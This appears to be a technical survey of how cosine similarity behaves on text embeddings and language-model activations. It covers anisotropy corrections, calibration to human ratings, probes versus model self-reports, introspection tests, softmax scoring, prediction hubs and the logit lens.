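The usual remedies adjust the embeddings but still compare them by cosine. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) found that a model's embeddings all share nearly the same component, their average vector. When embeddings have length 1, the squared length of this average vector is the typical cosine between a random pair. For BAAI's bge base en v1.5, the average vector has length 0.59, so two random Wikipedia sentences should have a cosine of about 0.35.

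Ren and colleagues removed the direction of the average vector from the embeddings of 38 models. Classification clearly improved for 29 and got clearly worse for none. The gains were small, at most 0.7 percentage points on the five models they examined more closely. They had deliberately added models with a long average vector, and the correction did not help a model whose average vector was short.

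Whitening is more drastic. It subtracts the average vector μ and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. Ren and colleagues tried whitening on five text-embedding models, and it lowered the scores of all five, by 0.6 to 5.2 points. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports better results with a version of whitening that changes the vectors as little as possible. It lowered GPT-2's average cosine from 0.997 to nearly 0 and improved agreement with human similarity ratings for the models whose vectors were most crowded together.

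These results are compatible. Whitening enlarges directions in which the vectors hardly vary, and in a trained text-embedding model those may contain mostly noise. In GPT-2, the dominant directions hide so much other information that flattening them still helps overall.

Ono and colleagues also show how much results can depend on the correction. They ran ten bias tests of a common type on seven models. These tests check whether the names of one group have higher cosines with pleasant words than the names of another group. Whitening changed more than 30 percent of the 70 results from statistically significant to not significant or the reverse, although the models were the same.

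### Translating cosines into human ratings

Many programs need a similarity cutoff. A semantic cache, for example, reuses a stored answer if a new question is similar enough to an old one. No single cutoff suits every embedding model, so Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, converts each model's cosines to a common scale without changing the vectors.

The scale comes from the STS Benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 5 for equivalent. Tacheny converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and calibrated six models:

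1. Compute the model's cosine for each rated pair in the training part of the benchmark.
2. Fit an increasing function that turns these cosines into values close to the ratings.
3. Apply the function to the cosines of new pairs.

Tacheny tried three kinds of function. The simplest is an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

f(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − b)))

where c is the cosine, a is a positive number that sets the steepness, and b is the cosine that becomes 0.5. With a = 10, a cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.73 if b is 0.7, and 0.27 if b is 0.9. The real differences were even larger. A cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human rating of 0.763 for one model and 0.189 for another.

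Calibrating cosines with an increasing function can't reverse the order of two sentence pairs. The most flexible of Tacheny's functions, a staircase, can at most give them the same score. After any such calibration, the negated regulation from Kersting and colleagues would still score at least as high as the harmless rewording. Calibration also can't separate true and false answers whose cosines overlap. Separating them would require different vectors or a different similarity formula.

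The calibrated values also depend on how people made the ratings. Tacheny applied the functions, without refitting them, to SICK-R and STR-2022, two datasets in which people rated how related the sentences were. The calibrated scores of all six models were generally too low, and for three models they were further from the ratings than the raw cosines were. With the S-shaped curve, the average error of all-mpnet on SICK-R rose from 0.041 to 0.111, while gte-base's fell from 0.262 to 0.072.

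One likely reason is the difference between relatedness and similarity of meaning. Tacheny can't isolate this cause because both the sentences and the instructions differed. Calibration still made the models more comparable, reducing the average gap between their scores on SICK-R from 0.169 to less than 0.08.

Human ratings therefore show only the approximate average rating that pairs with a given score received from people who followed particular instructions. Individual pairs can be far from this average. Tacheny notes that a calibrated score does not give the probability that a cached answer is correct. Ratings of sentences can validate a measure of texts, but not a measure of a language model's internals.

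### Low cosines between equivalent items

Word frequency can make cosines too low, whereas crowding makes them too high. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT, a 2018 language model that produces activations for whole sentences rather than continuing a text. The study took about 5,400 pairs of sentences containing the same word and compared BERT's vectors for that word. "Carry", for instance, has different meanings in carrying camping gear and in sound that carries over water.

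Zhou and colleagues counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine reached 0.8, the cutoff that worked best on the training data. For the most frequent tenth of the words, human experts had judged 54 percent of the pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25 percent reached the cutoff. Cosines still fell with frequency among pairs with the same human label after the researchers took the number of senses into account. The tendency of frequent words to have more senses therefore does not fully explain the difference.

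Their proposed explanation is that BERT's vectors for a common word are more scattered. For each of 39,621 words, they measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing ten of the word's vectors, and this radius had a correlation of 0.62 with word frequency. When a word's vectors are more spread out, fewer of them may lie within a given angle of another word's vector. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't explain why two uses of the same common word have low cosines.

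A simple correction for frequency hardly helped. In a second set of word pairs, cosine alone explained 44.3 percent of the variation in human ratings, and adding frequency raised this to 44.6 percent. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) reports that a later method did better by discounting the length of a word's vector according to its frequency. Older, fixed word vectors have different distortions. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) notes that words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings warrant, and that some words are close to very many others.

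Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found a more extreme case by comparing different vectors for the same sentence. They used BERT and three related models, and took three vectors from each:

- the average of the activations at all the ordinary tokens
- the activation at the classification token, a special token that these models add to represent the whole text
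- the activation at one randomly chosen token

The average and the classification vector both represent the whole sentence, so they should be close if the cosine measured shared information. In Electra and DeBERTa, they were almost at right angles. The random-token vector, which should contain less about the sentence, was very close to the average in all four models.

Nastase and Merlo then tested what each vector contained. They trained a linear probe on each kind of vector for each of the 216 language tasks in FlashHolmes, such as detecting whether a subject agrees with its verb. The scores below are averages over the tasks on word forms, and higher is better.

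| Model | Cosine of average and classification vector | Average vector | Classification vector | Random-token vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Low | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.559 |
| RoBERTa | High | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.521 |
| DeBERTa | Near 0 | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.652 |
| Electra | Near 0 | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.696 |

The mismatch between cosine and performance is clearest in Electra. Its average and classification vectors performed almost equally well although they were at right angles, while its random-token vectors did much worse despite their high cosine with the average. DeBERTa's two sentence vectors differed in score by 0.13, which is not small, though Nastase and Merlo describe their performance as close too. In RoBERTa, the two vectors had a high cosine but very different scores. Many of the individual scores for RoBERTa's classification vector are almost exactly one third. A probe could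 get that score by giving every item the same answer, so this probe may have learned nothing from the vector.

### Reading information that the angle hides

A small example shows how a probe can succeed where the cosine is near zero. Suppose the third entry of a vector is 1 if the subject of a sentence is singular and −1 if it is plural. Average vectors also have a 5 in the first entry, and classification vectors have a 5 in the second:

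| | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| Average vector | (5, 0, 1) | (5, 0, −1) |
| Classification vector | (0, 5, 1) | (0, 5, −1) |

The two vectors for the singular sentence have a dot product of 1 and a squared length of 26 each, so their cosine is 1/26, or about 0.04. The average vectors for the singular and the plural sentence have a cosine of 24/26, or about 0.92. Yet a linear probe that gives the third entry a weight of 1 and the others 0 correctly identifies whether the subject is singular or plural in all four cases.

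Unlike a linear probe, which can ignore most of a vector, a cosine includes every entry. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2025), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, convert embeddings to axes that people can interpret, so that the cosine is a sum with one term for each axis. Two embeddings can be very similar on one axis and still have a low cosine.

The probe results alone don't show that Electra's vectors work like this example, because Nastase and Merlo trained a separate probe for each kind of vector. The probes could have used different clues, or the same clues in different places. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on 4,004 English sentences built on 14 patterns of noun, verb and prepositional phrases. They trained a small neural network to compress the vector of one sentence into five numbers and, from those, produce the vector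 of another sentence with the same pattern.

For BERT and Electra, a network trained on one kind of vector did about as well on another kind. The five numbers for a given pattern also fell in the same region for either kind of vector. This is good evidence that one network can find the same information in vectors that are nearly at right angles. The result did not hold for DeBERTa, where the network had trouble detecting the patterns at all.

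Nastase and Merlo did not test text-embedding models or language models that generate text, and they compared vectors formed in different ways. In the example, two average vectors both have a 5 in the first entry, which makes their cosine too high rather than too low. The risk of a misleadingly low cosine is greatest when the vectors come from different places, such as different layers of a model, or its input and output vectors.

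### When cosine is a sound choice

Cosine is a sound choice for ranking texts by relatedness or similarity when the same encoder produced all the vectors, its developers trained it for cosine comparison, and its vectors are well spread. The training matters because a model can do its own task well even if the angles between its vectors have no useful meaning. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove that cosines are arbitrary in some linear models. On the STS Benchmark, cosines from Parupudi's ten encoders with well-spread vectors had an average rank correlation of 0.857 with human ratings, compared with 0.479 for those with crowded vectors.

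Users can check how evenly variance is spread across the embedding dimensions by embedding a large sample of their own texts and computing the top dimension's share. The average cosine between random pairs from the same sample gives the chance level. Choosing a fixed cutoff also requires human ratings of similar texts, made with the intended use in mind.

A raw cosine is a poor default for comparing the activations of a plain language model. Using a rank-based formula or removing the dominant directions may work better, but Parupudi's tests covered mostly short English texts. A probe is more suitable than either for finding out what an activation contains.

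A well-spread encoder can still miss the distinction that matters. Parupudi's tests included two sets of sentence pairs that people had labeled as paraphrases or not. One set contains questions from Quora. The other, PAWS, has many pairs that use nearly the same words in a different order, like "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". For the well-spread encoders, the rank correlation between cosine and label averaged 0.593 on the Quora pairs but only 0.236 on PAWS.

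## What a model says is similar and what its vectors show

Researchers can prompt a language model to rate how similar two things are, as they would ask a person, and check whether its ratings match the similarity of its activation vectors for those things. If they matched reliably, anyone could learn about the internals of a closed model by asking it questions.

### Ratings of number pairs

Numbers make a good test because they can be similar as strings of digits or as quantities. For example, 200 shares two digits with 100 but is much closer in value to 199, with which it shares none. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each kind of similarity contributes to a model's ratings.

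Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, were asked to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model received a million questions, because each pair appeared in both orders. All six models represent each of these numbers as a single token, so differences in tokenization could not affect the results.

The researchers compared the ratings with two distances. The string distance is the smallest number of digits that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other. The numerical distance reflects the finding that people distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones. For positive numbers, it comes to

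numerical distance = 1 − (smaller number / larger number)

| Pair | String distance | Numerical distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 199 and 200 | 3 | 0.005 |
| 785 and 685 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 785 and 791 | 2 | 0.008 |

Marjieh and colleagues turned both distances into similarities and fitted the equation

rating = α + β × string similarity + γ × numerical similarity

They also repeated the questions with each number inside int( ) or str( ), which programmers use to mark a value as a whole number or a string of characters. The table shows the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances explained, averaged over the six models.

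| Prompt | Both distances | Numerical distance alone | String distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| int( ) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| str( ) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

With plain numbers, adding string distance to numerical distance raised the explained share by 0.12. The int( ) prompt reduced this increase to about 0.08. Some influence of the digits is reasonable, since the question doesn't specify the kind of similarity.

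It is a mistake when the question is clearly about quantity. In another test, the models needed a compound at 785 parts per million and had to choose between test tubes at 685 and 791. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37 percent of such cases, and in 47 percent when the numbers had five digits. With three-digit numbers, the larger Llama-3.1-70B was wrong 11 percent of the time and GPT-4o 0.02 percent.

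Based on the ratings, we would have expected the opposite order for the last two. String distance alone explained 36 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11 percent in Llama-3.1-70B's. So a model's similarity ratings are a poor predictor of which kind of similarity it will use in another task.

### Two distances in one activation

Marjieh and colleagues then looked for both distances inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it the same rating prompt and took the activation at the final position, just before the rating. From this vector h of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe computes

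predicted distance = w · h + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The researchers trained one probe to predict string distance and another to predict numerical distance, using 9,500 random pairs. They chose layer 25 of 32 and tested the probes on 250,000 combinations of numbers up to 500. The table gives the correlations.

| | String probe | Number probe |
|---|---|---|
| True string distance | 0.650 | 0.393 |
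| True numerical distance | 0.527 | 0.917 |

True string distance and true numerical distance correlate at 0.266, so a perfect string probe would also correlate at 0.266 with numerical distance. The actual string probe reached 0.527, so it picked up a good deal of information about numerical value.

Marjieh and colleagues take this as a sign that the two representations are entangled, but the probe could also produce the result. If the digits are hard to read from the activation, a probe can reduce its errors by using numerical distance as a partial substitute, because the two distances are correlated.

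Even so, the experiment shows why it makes little sense to ask whether a model has "the same representation" of 199 and 200 without specifying which part of the vector. The two numbers should be very close along the number probe's direction, but about as far apart as two three-digit numbers can be along the string probe's direction. A cosine over all 4,096 entries would mix both kinds of information with everything else in the activation.

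The researchers used probes instead of computing such a cosine. The probes read a comparison of two numbers from a single activation, taken just before the model stated its rating, so some agreement between that activation and the rating is to be expected.

### Choices compared with cosines

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, directly compared models' answers with the cosine similarities between their internal vectors. They used eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 common English nouns.

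In the forced-choice task, a model received a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 trials, each noun appeared once with every other noun. In the free-association task, the model received one noun and wrote five associated words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per noun. In both tasks, two nouns counted as similar if they led to similar responses.

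For the internal measure, the researchers took each noun's activation at every layer, subtracted the average vector to reduce anisotropy, and computed the cosines. They then correlated these cosines with several other measures of similarity for the same pairs of nouns:

| Other measure | Average correlation with a model's cosines |
|---|---|
| Activations of the seven other models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
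| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A model's choices therefore contain some information about the angles between its vectors, but not enough to reconstruct them. On average, only one of a noun's five nearest neighbors according to the forced choices was also among its five nearest according to the activations, though with 5,000 nouns that is still far above chance.

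The other models' activations predicted the model's cosines much better than its own choices did. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because activations are more detailed measurements than choices, but it means that most of what the choices reveal could be common to many models. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this by predicting the cosines for nouns they had held back. FastText, BERT and the other models' activations together explained 56.9 percent of the variation. Adding the model's own answers raised this to 58.7 percent, so the answers do reveal a little that is specific to the model.

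When a model's answers about similarity don't match the cosines between its vectors, there are at least three possible explanations. The cosine may be a poor measure of what the vectors contain, the question may test something other than the intended knowledge, or the answer may not depend on the activations the researchers measured.

### Poor vector measures

*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) is one of two older studies that appear to show that models' answers about similarity are better than their vectors. Its result is not evidence of a mismatch inside GPT-4, because it compared GPT-4's answers with embeddings from a separate model, text-embedding-ada-002. GPT-4 rated the similarity of pairs of animals or vehicles from 0 to 20, and its ratings had a correlation above 0.6 with human ratings for mammals, birds and vehicles. Cosines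 between the embeddings did relatively poorly.

Capone, Auriemma and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Disambiguation*, took both the answers and the vectors from the same models. They used 236 pairs of sentences that shared a word, sometimes with the same meaning and sometimes with different meanings. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied out both sentences, explained how similar the word's two uses were, and rated the similarity from 1 to 100. The researchers then computed the cosine between each model's vectors for the word in the two copied sentences.

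| Model | Ratings and human ratings | Cosines and human ratings | Ratings and cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.404 | −0.020 | 0.042 |
| Gemma | 0.446 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3 | 0.616 | 0.110 | 0.118 |

These rank correlations use vectors from the last layer. Averaging the last four layers gave no better results. Anisotropy is unlikely to be the main cause. Random tokens had an average cosine of only 0.14 in Mistral, compared with 0.75 in Gemma, yet Mistral's cosines were no more informative than Gemma's.

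A more likely cause is the choice of layer. At the last layer, the activation above a word is the context vector for the next word. When the model copies a sentence, the next word is whatever follows in that sentence, regardless of what the target word means. In the experiments by Schiekiera and colleagues, cosines agreed best with forced choices about 30 percent of the way through the layers when the prompt focused on a single noun, and about 72 percent when the vectors came from ordinary sentences. Both are well before the last four layers.

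Capone and colleagues suggest that word meaning may be poorly represented in the vectors of single tokens. That is possible, but cosine similarity between vectors near the end of the network can't show it. They did not train a probe, which might have detected information about meaning that cosine similarity did not.

### Questions that change the task

Other studies report the opposite mismatch, in which the vectors contain information that the answers don't show. In *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also tested whether models can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They trained a probe on the word's activations and separately asked the model a yes-or-no question, with a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly. For BERT-large, the probe was right 65 percent of the time and the answers were right 53 percent of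 the time. For GPT-2, the figures were 58 and 49 percent.

BERT and GPT-2 are early models that were not trained to follow instructions, so they may have failed at answering questions rather than at distinguishing meanings. The results for T5, another early model, support this. Its large version scored 65 percent with a probe and 50 percent when asked. Flan-T5, a version trained on instructions that included this test, scored 68 and 59 percent.

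The probes also had an unfair advantage because they learned from labeled examples of the task, while most of the models answered without any. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) show how much this matters in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. They asked seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. With one worked example in the prompt, the models answered 50 to 70 percent of the questions correctly, while probes on their activations identified the larger number 93 to 99 percent of the time.

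The models compared two numbers in the same notation perfectly. With mixed notation, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, whatever the values were. After the researchers trained the models on the task, their average accuracy rose from 57 to 92 percent, close to the probes' average of 96 percent. The training may have created part of this ability as well as making existing information usable. GPT-4.1, a larger model, answered 94 percent of the questions correctly without this training.

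Larger models do not always close the gap, though. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) tested whether models can tell which words in a sentence a speaker would stress. On a task with three possible labels, the best commercial model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 60.5 percent, below the 62 percent scored by a baseline that used each word's majority label. In the paper, "represented" means only that a linear probe can recover the information.

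Even a probe can mislead if it uses a shortcut. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) had small Llama 3 models find lines in Augustine's sermons that were rhetorically parallel to a given line. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, probes scored 0.93 and the models' answers only about 0.18. But parallel lines usually stand close together, and ranking the candidates by their distance from the given line scored 0.98. The probes may have been able to pick up this clue from the activations, whereas the prompts removed it by presenting the candidates in random order. For parallels between whole stories, the probes and the answers both scored about 0.35.

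A model's written answers can also be more accurate than the best single-layer probes, as *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) found when Qwen2.5-7B judged whether documents were relevant to a query. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, and neither does a wrong answer.

A model's similarity ratings also depend on how the question is worded. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4o how "close" two numbers were instead of how "similar", its ratings moved toward numerical distance. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) recommends that prompts state what counts as similar, particularly when researchers compare models. The type of question can have an even larger effect. In the study of nouns, the same cosines had a correlation of 0.43 with forced choices and 0.18 with free associations.

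*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) builds a model's similarity space without using its activations. It uses the model's judgments about groups of three items instead, partly because people can take the same test. This is a sensible way to compare behavior, but the resulting space describes the model's answers and may not match the angles between its activations.

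### Answers that don't depend on the model's own internals

A model's answers can agree with its internals even if the model has no special access to them. Similar models trained on similar text learn similar things, so one model's answers may describe another model just as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to rule out this explanation.

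They used 21 open models and pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". For each pair, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences, S₁ and S₂:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

To measure the model's stated preference, they asked it about the sentences' grammar, for example which of the two was better English, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". When a prompt contained both sentences, they averaged the results over both orders of the sentences.

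If a model can consult its own knowledge, its stated preferences should predict its own direct preferences better than they predict another model's. The two models must be very similar for the test to be fair, because differences in training could otherwise explain the result. The closest comparison was between versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

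On the 294 pairs where the models did not nearly all agree, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's stated preferences correlated no better with its own direct preferences than with those of very similar models. Only the correlations between unrelated models were clearly lower, by about 0.03. The models were accurate by both measures, so they evidently understood the questions.

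In a second experiment, researchers asked models which of two words better continued a text. Some texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which had no correct answer that could make the models agree. The result was the same. After the researchers accounted for how similar two models' direct preferences were, a model predicted itself, if anything, slightly worse than expected.

This is strong evidence against special access in these tasks, though Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently. They measured probabilities rather than cosines, so their result does not directly cover similarity ratings. Binder and colleagues had earlier found that models could predict their own behavior better than other models could, but they had trained those models to predict themselves and had not controlled for how similar the models were.

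Later tests also found simpler explanations for apparent self-knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge their own temperature, the setting for how randomly a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which reviews the result, a model told to write a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting. Another model that saw only the prompt and the sentence judged the temperature just as accurately.

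*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment that tests a model's knowledge of its activations more directly. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had labeled sentences by where their activations in Llama-3.1-8B fell along a given direction. After seeing some labeled sentences, the model labeled new ones with accuracy well above chance. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the average input-token vector of each sentence, which contains nothing from the model's later layers. For directions along which the activations varied most, these probes matched or exceeded the model's accuracy. When Singh and colleagues instead used a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always giving the most common label.

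The model could therefore have worked out the labels from the text alone. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have special access to their internals in some tasks under favorable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

Researchers can show that an answer depends on a particular part of an activation only by intervening on that part. Marjieh and colleagues, Schiekiera and colleagues, and Yuchi and colleagues did not do this. For numbers, researchers could shift the activation along the string probe's direction while Llama-3.1-8B rates the similarity of 199 and 200. If a shift toward greater digit similarity raised the rating, and equally large shifts in random directions did not, the rating would depend on the probe's direction.

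## How a language model compares its context with possible next tokens

A model's answers to questions about similarity may have little to do with the angles between its vectors, but next-token prediction directly compares a vector for the input with a vector for every possible output. This comparison uses the dot product rather than the cosine, and the two measures can rank different tokens first.

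### The softmax comparison

After a text x, the model gives token y the probability

p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the context vector, g(y) is the unembedding vector of y, and their dot product is the token's score, or logit. The exponential function makes every score positive and magnifies the differences. The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

Suppose the context "Earth's natural satellite is the" has the vector (3, 4), with length 5, and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

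| Token | Unembedding vector | Length | Dot product | Cosine | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 63% |
| only | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 23% |
| lunar | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 14% |

"Lunar" points in exactly the same direction as the context, yet it is the least likely token because its vector is short.

The length of the context vector is the same for all three tokens, so it changes how far apart their probabilities are but not their order. Doubling the context vector to (6, 8) raises the probability of "moon" from 63 to 84 percent.

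In real models, unembedding vectors differ in length. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) measured their lengths in OLMo-1B, a small open model, after 10,000 training steps. Length increased with a token's frequency, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then decreased for the most common tokens.

The angle between a context and a token can be arbitrary. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* that adding one fixed vector to every unembedding vector leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because it changes all the scores by the same amount, which cancels out in the softmax. In the example, adding (1, −1) lowers every score by 1. The probabilities stay at 63, 23 and 14 percent, but the cosine between "lunar"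 and the context drops from 1 to 0.21. Nielsen and Grivas prove in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* that cosines between two unembedding vectors can be just as arbitrary.

### Tokens that are likely in many contexts

Hubs, items that are among the nearest neighbors of very many others, are a common problem in similarity searches. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) investigated whether next-token prediction has the same problem.

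Misleading hubs can arise when distances concentrate, meaning that all points are almost equally far apart. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this concentration with 10,000 distances between random points. In three dimensions the distances vary widely, but in 300 dimensions most are around 25 and none is below 20. A point slightly closer to the middle of the data can then become the nearest neighbor of many others without resembling any of them.

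To apply this idea to prediction, they define the distance between a context x and a token y as 1 − p(y|x), so the most likely tokens are the nearest. Their Theorem 1 states that these distances do not concentrate as the number of dimensions grows, unless the model comes to assign all tokens equal probability in every context.

Distances concentrate only if their variance becomes negligible compared with the square of their average. Over a vocabulary of v tokens, the distance 1 − p(y|x) averages 1 − 1/v, however many dimensions the vectors have, because the probabilities sum to one. The variance is the average squared difference between p(y|x) and 1/v, which approaches zero only if the probabilities become equal.

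The distances are unevenly spread. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, most have a probability near zero and so a distance near 1 from any given context, while a few likely tokens are clearly closer.

Hubs can still occur, because the theorem rules out only one of their causes. Nielsen and colleagues looked for them in five models with about 7 billion parameters each: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. They used three sets of 50,000 contexts, each a run of 20 words from books (Bookcorpus), Wikipedia (WikiText-103) or a mixed collection (Pile10k). For every context, they listed the ten most probable next tokens. They defined a hub as a token that appears in at least 100 of these lists. Pythia has about 50,000 tokens, so the average token appears in ten lists.

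For every model and set of contexts, at least one hub token appeared in more than 10,000 of the 50,000 lists. The biggest hubs were line breaks, punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "and", which are reasonable guesses in many places. For Pythia on Pile10k, the number of lists in which a hub appeared had a rank correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in that collection. The correlation was only 0.25 with frequencies from Bookcorpus, so the hubs depend on the kind of text.

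When Pythia's top prediction on Pile10k was a hub, it was correct 39 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for other tokens. Its overall accuracy was 37 percent, so roughly four-fifths of its top predictions were hubs. Hub predictions were also more accurate in the other 14 combinations of model and text collection, and the advantage ranged from 5 to 11 percentage points.

The higher accuracy may arise because frequent tokens occur where the next word is easy to guess, so it doesn't prove that favoring those tokens helps. Pythia's training history is better evidence that the preference is useful. Hubs existed from the start of training, but their correlation with token frequency was fairly weak at first and rose to 0.72 on Bookcorpus by the end.

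### Comparisons the model doesn't make

Researchers often compare two context vectors to judge whether two texts are similar, or two unembedding vectors to judge whether two tokens are. The model uses neither comparison to calculate its next-token probabilities. Attention does use dot products within the context, but Nielsen and colleagues expect no misleading hubs there because the only candidates are the tokens already in the context.

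Theorem 1 doesn't cover these other comparisons. Using cosine instead of distance makes no difference to the ranking once the vectors have length 1, because then

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

and the nearest neighbor is also the one with the highest cosine.

Nielsen and colleagues found misleading hubs among both context vectors and unembedding vectors. All distances between Pythia's context vectors for Bookcorpus were above 15, and only two were below 20. The hubs were contexts unrelated to the texts whose vectors were closest to theirs. Among unembedding vectors, the top hubs were mostly junk tokens that could hardly be similar to so many others. Pythia's were long runs of spaces, and one of OPT's was the placeholder "madeupword0000". These hubs did not correlate with token frequency.

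Concentration can't fully explain the hubs, because the unembedding vectors of OLMo, Mistral and Llama 3 had hubs without concentration. Nielsen and colleagues don't identify the cause. They recommend correcting for hubs before relying on such comparisons, although OLMo's unembedding vectors no longer had strong hubs after being scaled to length 1.

### The logit lens

A model normally compares its activation with the unembedding vectors only after the last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, makes the same comparison at earlier layers. If hₙ is the activation after layer n, the score of token y is

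scoreₙ(y) = norm(hₙ) · g(y)

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies to its last activation before unembedding. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the result as the token the model would choose if it had to commit to a prediction at that layer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where C would continue the repetition. The lens might show C entering the top 20 possible next tokens at layer 6 and rising to first place by the last layer.

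Making this comparison at earlier layers also assumes that those layers arrange information in the format that the unembedding vectors fit. The calculation works at every layer because the running vector always has the same number of entries, but those entries may not mean the same thing at each layer.

In the three-token example, suppose the activation at an earlier layer is (4, −3), and later layers rotate it by 90 degrees to (3, 4). Without the rescaling, the lens gives a score of 4 to "only", 0 to "lunar" and −3 to "moon", so "moon" seems the least likely token, although the activation already contains everything needed to predict it.

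The tuned lens, by Belrose and colleagues (2023), corrects for such differences. For each layer, it learns a matrix A and a vector b, and computes

scoreₙ(y) = norm(A hₙ + b) · g(y)

Training adjusts A and b until the resulting probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the example, training could set A to the rotation, which would put "moon" first.

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final probabilities, so if an early layer contains little information about the next token, the lens can do this best by favoring common tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used a tuned lens and found that frequent tokens dominate the predictions of early layers. The model itself may start by guessing frequent tokens, which would fit the hubs in its final predictions, but the lens's training may explain part of the result.

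Neither lens shows what information the model uses. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may drop out of the top ranks in later layers, and, as *PatchLens* notes, information that later layers depend on may never appear as a top token. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers because the lens can be unreliable in earlier ones. It treats the lens results as evidence of what one can decode from an activation, not of what caused the output.

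### Cosines in place of scores

Some studies compare activations with token vectors using the cosine instead of the dot product. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) reports that the cosine between GPT-2's running vector and the vector of the most likely next token increases from layer to layer. This fits the idea that the model builds its prediction gradually. But some of the increase is expected, because the most likely token is by definition the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the last activation.

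*From Tokens to Words* (2024) compares dot products with cosines. The researchers artificially split words into fragments and used both measures to test whether the activation at the last fragment matched the input-token vector of the whole word. The results were nearly identical across the layers, possibly because input-token vectors can be similar in length. In the OLMo-1B checkpoint that Lopardo and colleagues examined, most had lengths between 0.8 and 1. The lengths of its unembedding vectors varied much more, so the two measures may not agree for those.

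In *Cosine Similarity as Logits?*, Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) propose a "knowledge probe", a test of which facts one can retrieve from a language model. The probe uses the model's own embedding vectors, with cosines as scores.

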